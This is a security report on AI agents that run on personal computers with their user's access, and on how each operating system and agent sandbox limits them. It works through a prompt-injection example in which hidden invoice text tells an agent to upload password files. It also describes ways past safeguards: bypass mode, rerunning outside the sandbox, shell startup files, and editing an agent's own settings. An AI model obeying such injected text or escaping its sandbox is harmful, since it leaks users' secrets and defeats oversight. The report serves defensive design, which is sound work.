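# AI agents that run on a personal computer with their user's full access

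## What it means for an agent to have its user's full access

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, or operating the screen, mouse and keyboard. Many of these agents run on the host, the user's everyday computer, where they can read, change, delete and send whatever the user can. Others are confined behind limits that the operating system enforces, inside a simulated computer, or on a different machine. Confinement takes time to set up, breaks some tasks and blocks access to files and programs the agent might need. How much it helps depends on how much the agent could reach without it.

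A language model on its own only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is an ordinary program, such as one that writes a file or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Software around the model, often called the harness, sends it the user's request and a description of the tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is done. Agents that work through the screen follow the same pattern. In the loop that OpenAI's *Computer use* describes for developers, the model returns clicks and keystrokes, the harness performs them in order, and a new screenshot goes back to the model. Because the model acts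 on the computer only through the harness, the agent can do only what the harness is allowed to do.

### Why a program inherits its user's access

When someone starts a program, the operating system runs it under that person's account and uses the account to decide which files the program may read or change. This decision normally ignores what the program is for. Anything the program starts runs under the same account, so a command that an agent runs has the same access as the agent. This is called ambient authority, meaning that a program has access because of the account it runs under, without anyone naming or requesting the particular resource in advance.

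Ordinary software has ambient authority too, and people have accepted this for decades. A spreadsheet program could perhaps open its user's private keys and mail them to a stranger, but its makers wrote no code to do so. An agent with a shell is different because the model writes its commands as it works, so a single plausible-looking command could do almost anything the account permits.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likens this to ring 0, the unrestricted processor mode in which the core of an operating system runs. The comparison overstates the agent's access a little. An agent in an ordinary account normally needs an administrator's rights to rewrite that core or read another user's private files, and macOS requires separate consent for some kinds of access. For example, OpenAI tells users of Codex, its coding agent, to grant Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions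 before the agent can operate Mac apps. On a laptop with one user, though, nearly everything of value belongs to that user's account, and much of what remains protected is software that anyone could reinstall.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Full access is the opposite of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. The classic statement of the principle is in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason for it was that it limits the damage from accident or error, and that reason applies to a well-behaved agent as much as to a hijacked one.

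*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a blog post from December 2025, applies the principle to agents by giving each one its own user account, with a home folder and an explicit list of the files, commands and network destinations it can use. Its argument is a comparison with people, who rarely share their full privileges even with those they trust. The comparison is fair, but someone has to write the list, and users may not know beforehand what a delegated task will need.

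Norman Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a problem that ambient authority can cause. A company ran a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler was allowed to write to a system folder so it could store usage statistics, but the folder also held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost. The compiler was a deputy with its own access, acting on a user's instructions, and the file name alone didn't show whose authority it should use.

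An agent is a deputy of this sort, and probably an easier one to confuse. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a PDF, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The instructions can be in plain English. Agents are vulnerable because, as Li and colleagues explain, the user's request, the output of a tool and the contents of a file all reach one model, which cannot reliably separate them. Developers train models to resist these attacks. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, reports such training for Meta's personal agent, then describes a system built on the assumption that the agent may be under attack anyway. MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states that an adversary who takes control of the behavior of an agent on a host gains the agent's level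 of access.

### Local authority and account authority

Full access gives an agent both local authority and account authority. Local authority is the power to read and write files (a folder of photographs, for example), start and stop programs, and use devices such as a camera or a plugged-in drive. Account authority is the power to act in the user's name on other people's computers, for example by sending an email from a web mailbox. The agent can do this through a browser session, a token (a stored code used in place of a password) or a connected service.

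The browser connects an agent's access to the computer with access to the user's online accounts. After a person signs in, a website leaves a session cookie on the computer, which identifies that person on later visits. According to Notebookcheck, such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or second factor. Cookies are stored among the user's own files, so an agent with access to those files may be able to use them to enter the user's accounts, though browsers and operating systems make this harder. An agent that operates the user's regular browser does not need to copy the cookies. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app's own browser keeps separate data, while an extension for Chrome lets the agent use the existing profile, open tabs and signed-in sessions.

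Running an agent on a separate machine limits its access to the user's computer but may not limit its access to the user's accounts. The browser described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* runs on a separate computer in the cloud and takes no cookies, saved passwords or sign-ins from the user's device. However, the user can sign in to websites there, and each session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. The model doesn't see the password the user types into OpenAI's sign-in form. This protects against theft of the password, but the agent can still act through the open session, and an email it sends by mistake is as hard to recall as one sent from the user's own computer.

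### A folder of invoices

Suppose a freelancer has a folder of sixty invoices from suppliers, saved as PDFs with names like scan0041, and asks an agent to rename each by date and supplier and file them by year. The agent needs to read that folder, write to a destination folder and run a program that extracts text from PDFs. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent must also send the invoice text there. It doesn't need any other network connection, the browser or the mailbox for this task, but it can reach all of them if it runs on the host without further limits.

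| Within reach | Needed? | What a mistake could do | What a prompt injection could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoices and the destination folder | Yes | Misfile or overwrite invoices | Alter, delete or leak them |
| Other documents, photographs, attached drives | No | Delete or move files after a wrong path | Copy them to a stranger, or destroy them |
| Keys, tokens and passwords saved in files | No | Expose a secret in a log or in text sent to the model | Send the secret to someone who can use it elsewhere |
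| Signed-in browser and mailbox | No | Send a message to the wrong client | Write to clients in the freelancer's name, or reset other passwords by email |
| Installed programs and startup settings | No | Break a program | Install software that keeps running after the agent stops |

The first row is easy to overlook. If the agent moves the invoices one at a time into a folder called 2026, but an earlier step failed to create that folder, the usual move command on a Mac or Linux machine renames the first invoice to 2026. It then gives each later invoice the same name, overwriting the one before, until only the last is left. Every step uses only the access that the task needs, so least privilege would not have prevented the loss, but a backup would have let the user recover the invoices.

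Injection is possible here because other people wrote the documents. A supplier, or someone posing as one, could add a line in white text on a white page that tells the agent to collect any file with "password" in its name and upload it. An agent running on the host would have the access to do this. The same agent could instead run in an environment that contains only the two folders and has egress control, a limit on where a program may send data over the network. If the only permitted destination is the model's provider, the agent would find no password files and have no direct route to the attacker. It could still ruin the invoices, but its blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has, would shrink from everything in the freelancer's account to sixty PDFs. The gap between the access the agent has and the access it uses is built into this example. Measurements are needed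 to find how wide that gap is in real tasks and how often models err or obey a hidden instruction.

Running an agent on a separate computer does not protect the accounts it needs for its task. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software among the jobs for its cloud browser, and an agent needs the accounting login to do them. A hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank details would exploit that same access, so other checks have to catch it. OpenAI designed the browser to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user financially, but it may not treat a new account number in a supplier's record as such an action.

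### Ways of narrowing the access

A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. People who answer many prompts pay less attention to each, an effect called approval fatigue. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives had this in mind when they reserved approvals for more sensitive actions. In classifier review, a second AI model checks each proposed action and blocks risky ones, as in Codex's Auto-review and the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the user or the classifier wrongly approves an action, the agent can carry it out with whatever access it has.

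Other arrangements give the agent less access. In a process sandbox, the operating system limits file and network access for a program and everything it starts. A container gives the agent its own view of files and processes but usually shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. The agent can also run on a separate computer, either a spare one or one in the cloud.

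Bypass mode lets an agent act without prompts. Claude Code calls it "bypass permissions", and it forms part of "Full Access" in Codex. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a similar choice in OpenAI's agent for general office tasks. In the most cautious setting, the agent works in its own storage area and asks before doing anything else. With auto-review, an AI decides when to ask. Full access lets the agent edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, all without approval. OpenAI warns on the settings page that this "significantly increases the risk of data loss". Turning off prompts has different consequences inside a VM that holds one project and no logins, because the VM still limits what the agent can reach.

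### From coding tools to personal agents

Li and colleagues trace how agents gained their access one feature at a time from 2022 to 2026, through tool-calling loops, standard connections to outside services, memory that outlasts a session, and installable extensions. They examined five widely used systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found file access, a shell and network access in essentially all of them. Each also had some form of sandbox, although Li and colleagues caution that they recorded only whether a sandbox was present, not how well it protected the user. They think protection lagged because the makers of agents treated the model as a cooperative component, whereas the designers of operating systems had assumed that a running program might be hostile. Trusting the model was perhaps easier for programmers, because many of them routinely keep earlier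 versions of their files.

OpenClaw extended this arrangement beyond coding. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It is a free, open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, calls an outside model such as Claude or one of OpenAI's, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. According to Pirch and colleagues, it needs keys for the model, credentials for the owner's accounts, access to local files and third-party plugins to act for its owner. It can also extend itself by installing skills, which are packages of instructions that may include programs. By May 2026 the project had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and over a hundred catalogued vulnerabilities.

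Large companies then brought agents to people who would never install such software. ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud on web and mobile, and the desktop app can also use local files and programs with permission, according to a July 2026 OpenAI statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* describes the local mode as essentially Codex without the displays meant for programmers.

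Meta's Muse, launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, runs in the cloud. Sheasha describes a dedicated VM for each user, with the agent in a container inside it and the credentials for connected services held outside the container, where the agent does not see them. A component called Sentinel allows each proposed action, blocks it, or refers it to the user. The user can talk to the agent from a phone, and an error in the VM does not by itself affect files on the user's laptop. The agent can still act on the user's accounts, because the VM stores the credentials for every service the user connects.

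OpenAI's Dots followed on September 29. Each has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. With permission, it can also work directly on its owner's laptop. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that his started with a virtual Linux machine and no other access, then asked for more as tasks required it. He listed the lack of access to his computer's files as a drawback of cloud agents, gave his agent access to his Mac, and complained that he could connect only one Mac at a time. He also wanted Dots to be able to join his private network through a service called Tailscale. Muse can already do this, which may let it reach machines at home while running in Meta's cloud.

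## How Windows, macOS and Linux decide what an agent may touch

Windows, macOS and Linux all start with the user account when deciding what an agent may touch. User accounts are meant to keep people who share a computer out of one another's files. An operating system's rules show what an agent could do if every part worked as intended, but they don't show how often an agent would do it or whether the enforcement has flaws.

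### Accounts

Each file has a record of who owns it and who else may read or change it. This stops one person from reading a colleague's private folder on a shared machine, but it hardly restrains programs the owner runs, because they have ambient authority, meaning they automatically get the owner's permissions.

One remedy is to give the agent its own account, so that the operating system's separation between users also applies between the user and the agent. McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* describes an attempt to do this. The writer installed OpenClaw on a Mac Mini under a standard account without administrator rights. OpenClaw's built-in security audit, which covers its own settings and not the Mac's, found nothing wrong except a firewall that was switched off. But from the agent's account, the writer could still list the files in the personal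 home folder on the same machine, including documents, downloads and OneDrive files.

The writer doesn't know why. Recent versions of macOS normally close Documents, Desktop and Downloads to other accounts, but they may still let those accounts list the home folder itself, and a folder that a cloud service creates there may lack the usual protection. That would explain the OneDrive files better than the documents. The test in the post only listed files, which reveals their names but doesn't prove that the agent could open them. Running chmod 700, which lets only the owner enter a folder, shut the agent's account out. One unexplained case is weak evidence of how common the gap is, but the same test is worth running for anyone who relies on a separate account, since the agent's own audit may not cover it.

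### Consent on the Mac

macOS adds a second check to the account's permissions. Apple calls it Transparency, Consent, and Control, or TCC. It covers certain kinds of data, such as contacts, photographs and the contents of the Documents folder, and certain abilities, such as using the microphone or controlling other programs. When an app first tries to use one of these, macOS works out which app is responsible, looks for an earlier decision about that app and, for many categories, asks the user if it finds none. It stores the answer and applies it from then on. The most powerful permissions take more effort, because the user has to open the Privacy & Security settings and switch the app on there.

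TCC therefore identifies the app as well as the person, so a user can let one program into the Documents folder and refuse another. This is less useful for controlling agents, because macOS generally attributes a command's actions to the app that started the command. If someone runs a coding agent in Terminal, the Mac's window for typed commands, the permission dialog names Terminal. If the user approves, the permission also covers later commands run from Terminal, whether the person or the agent wrote them.

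The categories are also broad. To let the agent read a folder of invoices inside Documents, the freelancer would have to give it access to everything else there too. Other valuable files aren't in any category, such as the keys for logging in to other machines, which programmers usually keep in a hidden folder.

### Why operating the screen takes such broad permission

An agent that works through the Mac's screen normally needs two permissions, Accessibility and Screen Recording. Apple designed Accessibility for people with disabilities. A screen reader has to find every button and read every label in whatever program its user opens, and software for someone who can't hold a mouse has to press those buttons, so the permission applies across the whole Mac. According to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, the system alerts the user when an app first tries to take control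 this way, and the user must then specifically grant access. In its list of privacy settings, Apple describes Accessibility as allowing apps to run scripts and system commands to control the Mac.

OpenAI put this permission to a new use in April 2026, when it let Codex work in Mac apps in the background with its own cursor. Codex reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of a window that lists its buttons, text fields and contents. This gives the model the exact words in a table, so it doesn't have to read them from an image. The same permission would expose the text of a private chat or a bank statement in another window.

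The Screen Recording permission lets an agent see the screen, which it needs to do when an app provides a poor description of its interface or shows something without text, such as a drawing. The agent can capture whatever is on display, including a notification that arrives while it is working.

These two grants can undo decisions the user made elsewhere in TCC. Suppose a user has refused an agent access to contacts. With Accessibility, the agent may still be able to open the Contacts app and read the names from its window. TCC doesn't block this because the Contacts app is allowed to read its own data. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with Contacts in place of the compiler. Once an agent can operate other apps, the user can therefore have less fine-grained control than the list of separate permissions in the settings suggests.

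### What macOS 27 changed

Apple set the public release of macOS 27 for September 14, 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS 27 Golden Gate*. Employers had long been able to grant an app the Accessibility permission on company Macs without involving the employee, through a management profile, a file of settings sent out by the IT department. Apple deprecated this ability in macOS 26.2 and removed it in 27.0, according to Apple documentation that an engineer quotes in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*.

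Apple describes the replacement as a single dialog that asks the employee for permission, naming the organization and the app and giving the organization's reason. Choosing Allow applies all the requested defaults at once, and choosing Not Now brings back the separate prompts. An organization can use the dialog to request permissions such as Accessibility, camera and microphone access, but not screen recording, so an employer deploying an agent that operates the screen would also need the employee's cooperation for screen recording.

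Developers who tested the betas found that they did not always behave as documented. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one team reported that the fifth beta silently ignored the old profiles. Another found that the profiles still worked on a freshly erased Mac, but that the employee could now switch the permission off. When it was switched back on, the app's own check succeeded but its actual requests failed. Apple's engineer replied that the next beta fixed important bugs, and that users were meant to be able to switch the permission off: "We really want the user to be in control here." A later tester found that turning the permission off and on again worked, and that profiles still appeared to grant it. In August, Microsoft (2026) warned customers that users could disable Accessibility regardless of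 their employer's settings, and that doing so would interfere with its software for preventing data leaks.

Apple also renamed the permission from "Accessibility" to "Device Control and Data Access", which describes more clearly what an agent gets. The change surprised some administrators. In the thread *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control* (dmccluskey, 2026), one was still asking how to configure the setting the day after the public release.

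A second group of changes closes off data that belongs to other apps. macOS used to ask the user when a program tried to open files in the private storage of an app from a different developer. Version 27 denies access by default, and the user can allow it only through the entry in Privacy & Security. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* points out that the program still receives a normal-looking path, and the later refusal looks like a missing file. An agent might conclude that the file is missing and create a new one somewhere else, or carry on without it.

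Apple extended similar protection to the data folders of a few apps that don't use such private storage. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes the accidental discovery of this change, when Terminal suddenly lost access to Firefox's profile folder. A browser profile holds session cookies, so the protection closes one route from local authority to account authority. It covers only apps Apple has picked, and it doesn't stop an agent from operating the browser through its window. The same post reports that Apple moved TCC's database so that a program with access to the whole disk can no longer edit the record of what the user has allowed.

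macOS has a "Remote Desktop" permission that is separate from screen recording. In *Public API to silently query "Remote Desktop" TCC authorization status*, the maker of a remote-control app describes testing it in the fourth beta of macOS 27. Granting Remote Desktop alone left the standard check for screen recording negative, while granting screen recording alone turned it positive. Some developers noticed the permission in macOS 27, but it seems to be older. N-able's *Configure macOS for Take Control sessions*, instructions for a remote-support product, dates it to macOS 15. According to N-able, it doesn't expire, whereas the screen capture permission it replaced for that product needed monthly approval. OpenAI's instructions for Codex ask for Screen Recording, and there is little sign that agents use Remote Desktop yet. If agent makers adopt it, users will lose a monthly reminder that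 something can watch their screen.

### Windows and the agent as a second user

User Account Control, or UAC, is the Windows dialog that appears when a program wants administrator rights. Windows normally starts programs with ordinary rights, even when the user is an administrator, and raises a program's rights only if the user agrees. The program then keeps those rights until it closes. UAC protects the system and the software that everyone on the computer shares. An agent could empty the user's Pictures folder without triggering the dialog, because doing so doesn't require administrator rights. Windows has also traditionally let one desktop program read another's windows and send it clicks, unless the other program runs with administrator rights, so an agent that operates the screen hasn't needed anything like the Mac's Accessibility grant.

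Microsoft first addressed this by treating the agent as a separate user. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* introduced agent accounts, the agent workspace and Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through the user's apps. The agent has its own standard account and its own session, which is what Windows creates when someone signs in, and it works on a separate desktop. Programs that the agent starts run under its account, so Windows can distinguish its actions from the user's. Users share files with it as they would with another person who has an account on the same PC.

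Windows treats an agent as a separate user of the PC. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists a known problem in which someone who shuts down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation may see a warning that another person is still using it.

The workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone on the device. An agent can then request access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft had stated as a principle that agents would reach only what the user explicitly permitted, but in the early preview, once the setting was on, agents that needed these folders got read and write access to them. By December 2025, newer preview builds asked for consent and offered three choices for each agent: always allow, ask every time, or never.

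The three choices cover all six folders together, so if the freelancer's invoices are in Documents, giving the agent access to them also opens the family photographs in Pictures. The user can instead share a single folder with the agent's account. Outside the six folders, the agent has only limited access to the user's profile, where browsers on Windows normally store their cookies. It can use programs installed for all users and open any folder that all accounts can open. In late 2025 Microsoft described the workspace as a private preview, so these rules are better evidence of what Microsoft intended than of what most Windows users had.

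### Microsoft Execution Containers

A second account suits an agent that works separately from the user. It suits coding agents less well, because they start many short commands and need the user's tools and files. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), announced in June 2026, can instead confine part of what runs in the user's session. MXC is a single way to request several kinds of isolation, not only containers. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes process isolation and session isolation as the first to arrive.

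For process isolation, a developer writes a policy that lists which folders a program may read, which it may change and what network access it may have. The policy can also restrict the clipboard and the display. MXC translates the policy into the operating system's existing controls and starts the program under them. On Windows, these controls build on AppContainer, which gives the program its own restricted identity within the user's account. The program can open a file only if the file's permissions allow that identity. In effect, the program loses its ambient authority, which is the access it would otherwise get just by running under the user's account.

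Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC), illustrates this with an agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's code. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it should not change that configuration. An unconfined agent might edit it as the quickest way to finish, and break the site. Under MXC the attempt should fail whatever the model outputs, because the agent does not control the policy.

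MXC protects users only if an agent's developer builds it into the agent. The developer can choose to confine only the code that the model writes, only the tools, or the whole agent. Anything left outside keeps the user's full access. Someone also has to work out the policy. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the software, describes an audit mode that records which files a trusted tool touches and drafts a policy from the record. The notes repeat Microsoft's warning never to use this mode with untrusted code, because isolation is off during the recording.

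Session isolation is closer to the agent workspace. The agent runs under a separate account, isolated from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. Windows attributes everything the agent does to that account, which may be local or part of Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organizations. This isolation would suit an agent that operates apps, since it couldn't read the user's windows or type into them. But the first release supports only non-interactive sessions, which have no desktop for an agent to click on, so it offers little to an agent that works through the screen. Microsoft left further capabilities to later releases.

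Microsoft made MXC generally available on October 7, 2026. Process isolation works on ordinary copies of Windows 11 from version 24H2. According to Microsoft's August documentation, session isolation still required an Insider Preview build, which is a test version of Windows. It is unclear whether session isolation has since reached ordinary copies, or whether it now includes a desktop. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that support MXC, and Claude Code among those expected to follow. As of December, tools for IT departments to manage the policies centrally were still due "soon".

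During the preview, Microsoft warned in its documentation that no MXC profile should be treated as a security boundary. Origin quoted the warning in a June tour of the source code, and added that it was documenting how the isolation works, not whether it holds. Microsoft removed the warning on October 6, the day before the first stable release, but according to the personal notes, none of the underlying isolation methods changed at that point. The notes recommend treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents for now, which seems sensible until independent tests exist. A general release means that developers can build on the software, not that it can contain a determined attacker.

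An agent's actions are also still harder to distinguish from the user's when it runs in the user's own session than when it runs in a separate one. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tagging the processes that an agent starts so that an organization can trace them afterwards. In its October announcement, Microsoft said that using Entra to distinguish an agent's activity from a person's was not yet available but coming soon.

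### Linux

Linux has much the same account model as macOS, and most versions have no general consent system for programs installed in the usual way. The older display software, X11, lets any program, including an agent, read other windows and record keystrokes. Desktops based on the newer Wayland normally prevent this and ask the user before sharing the screen.

Linux has several features that can be combined to confine a program. One of them, namespaces, gives a program its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the folder tree, the list of running processes or the network. The program can't open a file by name if that file isn't in its version of the folder tree.

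Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. It can stop a program from attaching a new disk or inspecting another process, for example, but it can't readily filter calls by file name, so developers usually combine it with other limits.

Landlock lets a program give up access to files, and on newer kernels to some network connections, for itself and everything it later starts. The program doesn't need administrator rights to do this, and it can't take the access back.

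An agent's harness could use these parts to start each command in a space that contains only the folder of invoices and the destination folder. MXC does something similar on Linux, by default through Bubblewrap, an existing tool that combines namespaces and seccomp. None of these parts shows the user a prompt, and each takes effect only if whoever writes or starts the agent sets it up. The command also still runs as the same user, so the system's records may not show whether a person or an agent deleted a file.

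### The systems compared

The table sets the usual arrangement on each system beside those that Microsoft and Linux developers provide for confining a program.

| Arrangement | Who the system identifies as acting | What it grants | For how long | Can it tell the agent from the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS, ordinary app with TCC | The user's account and the responsible app | The account's files, with protected data and abilities only after consent | Usually until the user revokes it; screen capture can need monthly approval | Sometimes. An agent in Terminal counts as Terminal |
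| Windows, ordinary program with UAC | The user's account | Everything the account can reach, and administrator rights after a prompt | While the program runs | Not by default, though organizations can tag an agent's processes |
| Windows, agent workspace (preview) | The agent's own account | Shared programs and folders, and six personal folders by consent | Until the user changes the setting, or one request at a time | Yes |
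| Windows, MXC process isolation | A restricted identity within the user's account | The files and network access in the policy | While the confined program runs | Partly. It can tell the confined program from others |
| Windows, MXC session isolation (in August 2026, test versions only) | A separate local or Entra account | What the policy and that account allow | Until the owner or employer changes the policy or removes the account | Yes |
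| Linux, ordinary program | The user's account | Everything the account can reach | While the program runs | No |
| Linux with namespaces, seccomp or Landlock | Usually the user's account | What the developer leaves within reach | While the confined program runs | Partly. It can tell a confined program from others, but records may show only the user |

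## Process sandboxes, containers, virtual machines and separate computers

If the freelancer's agent obeyed the white text hidden in a supplier's invoice, it might write a shell command that uploads passwords.txt from the home folder to a stranger's web server. The command needs to read the file and connect to the server. On an ordinary computer it can do both, because the agent can read any file its user can and home computers rarely restrict outgoing connections.

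Isolation can stop an agent from reading data, sending it out, or both, and the tools differ in which they block by default. The makers' documentation is good evidence of which component should block a command, but it can't show how well that component withstands a determined attacker.

### Process sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code can run each shell command in a process sandbox. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, a part of macOS that checks what a program tries to do against a list of rules. On Linux it uses Bubblewrap, which gives the command its own view of the files and the network. The same limits apply to any script the command starts, so moving an upload into a separate script would not avoid them.

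According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. But it can read most of the computer, including the files where programmers usually keep SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and Amazon cloud credentials. The kernel therefore opens passwords.txt, and the first half of the attack succeeds.

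The upload then can't reach the network directly, because Seatbelt or Bubblewrap lets the command connect only to a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the stranger's server against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. If the server isn't listed, a user who approves actions by hand sees a prompt. In auto mode, the agent has to name the server along with the command, and the classifier reviews both. In bypass mode, the proxy allows the connection unless the user or an administrator has set a strict allowlist. Without one, the passwords can leave the computer even though the sandbox is working normally.

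Claude Code also lets the model ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. The user or the classifier normally decides whether to allow this, but in bypass mode the command reruns without a prompt. A setting called strict sandbox mode removes the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox.

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow its permission rules instead, so blocking a file in the sandbox does not stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Local MCP servers, add-on programs that connect the agent to other software, run with the user's full access. When Claude operates the screen, it works on the user's real desktop.

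Users can partly close the gap by listing files that sandboxed commands may not read. Anthropic supplies no ready-made list of credential files, so each user has to work out which ones to include. On Linux, a user can instead mask a credential. The command then gets a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value only on requests to permitted servers. A hijacked command could still use the credential on those servers, but it couldn't copy it and send it elsewhere.

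Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default. If the user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless another setting forbids that. Cisco's *OpenClaw hype, risk and my first impression* (2026) describes a March trial of OpenClaw in which the sandbox also had to be switched on.

OpenAI turns Codex's sandbox on by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Seatbelt on the Mac, Bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, and a separate sandbox for Windows. Claude Code has no sandbox of its own for commands that run directly on Windows, although Microsoft offers developers MXC for that purpose. Codex has three sandbox modes:

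- **Read-only** lets Codex inspect files but requires approval for edits and commands.
- **Workspace-write** lets it edit files and run commands within the current folder, with the network off.
- **Danger-full-access** removes the limits on files and the network.

In workspace-write mode, the command can't reach the stranger's server because the operating system gives it no network access, and Codex has to request approval to run it with access. The command can probably still read passwords.txt. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says this mode lets Codex read files and edit within the workspace, and describes separate rules for making secrets unreadable. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer feature, still in beta, that lets a user write a profile allowing access only to a project and the system files that common tools need. This would keep the command from reading passwords.txt.

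In Codex, network access and the proxy that restricts it are separate settings, so a user who enables only network access gives commands an unrestricted connection.

Codex also recommends read-only mode when it starts in a folder without version control, which programmers use to keep earlier copies of files. The freelancer's invoices are probably in such a folder. A user can turn off the prompts without choosing "Full Access", and Codex then does what it can within the sandbox.

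### Why both files and the network need limits

Limits on writing files don't stop a secret from leaking, since a command that can read a key and reach any server can upload it. Network limits alone are easy to get around. The hijacked command could add the upload to a shell startup file, a list of commands that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The next time the freelancer opened one, the upload would run outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic makes both points in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and its later documentation.

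For the same reason, both companies protect some files inside folders that the agent can otherwise change. Codex keeps its own settings and the project's version-control records read-only. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings and certain scripts that run automatically, because a command that edited them could widen its own access.

Egress control also depends on which destinations the user permits. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let stolen data leave the computer, since anyone can have an account there. By default, the proxy checks the server's name but does not inspect the encrypted traffic.

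### Containers

In a container, the command fails because the freelancer's home folder is not in the container. Nobody had to identify passwords.txt as sensitive. If the user mounts the home folder, which makes it available inside the container, the command can read the file.

A container does not necessarily restrict the network. OpenAI's example container for Codex adds a firewall that allows connections only to listed destinations, which would block the upload. OpenAI calls this firewall a starting point and advises users who rely on it to add protection against tricks with domain names.

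The example also includes Bubblewrap, so Codex can keep its own sandbox inside the container. If the container blocks features Bubblewrap needs, OpenAI suggests treating the container as the boundary and running Codex with full access inside it. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, and recommends this only for trusted code.

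Some agents run only partly in a container. According to Cisco, OpenClaw can run its tools in Docker, a common container system, while its gateway, the main program that coordinates the agent, stays on the host. The writer thought this meaningfully reduced the damage the agent could do, but still created a separate Mac account without administrator rights and put off giving the agent full disk access for iMessage. These precautions make sense because the container does not limit the gateway.

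OpenShell, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, can place a whole agent such as Claude Code or OpenClaw inside the boundary. The agent's built-in file and web tools should then face the same limits as its shell commands. NVIDIA describes controls on four things:

- **Files.** Landlock, the Linux feature that restricts a program's file access, permits only listed folders. NVIDIA leaves the host's credential folders off the default list, so the kernel should refuse to open passwords.txt.
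- **The network.** Every outgoing connection passes through a proxy, which blocks any that no rule permits, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces default-deny networking* (2026).
- **Processes.** The agent runs without administrator rights, and seccomp blocks system calls that could help it gain more.
- **Model requests.** OpenShell can redirect the text that an agent sends to its model, for example to a server that the user's employer controls.

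OpenShell fixes the rules for files and processes when it creates the sandbox, so the agent can't loosen them during a task. The user can change the network rules while the agent runs, for example to permit one more website. OpenShell's defaults limit what the agent can read more than Claude Code's do, which could keep a password from leaking through a permitted site. But the agent could still read a password saved in the project folder.

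### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic chose a VM for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it didn't expect the users to be able to judge shell commands. A programmer may notice that a command would delete the wrong files, but a permission prompt showing that command is little help to someone who can't read it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, argues that such users need a boundary that is always on.

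In Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside a VM on the user's computer. The VM had its own Linux kernel, files and list of running programs. Cowork mounted the folder the user chose and a settings folder, and the agent could see nothing else on the host. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the system's store for passwords.

The command would try to open passwords.txt, but the VM's kernel would not find it. If the freelancer had left a copy among the invoices, the command could read that copy, and only egress control could stop it from sending the contents to the stranger. Cowork had a proxy with a list of permitted destinations for this purpose. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in the design. Two of them work outside the VM's kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent gained administrator rights inside the VM.

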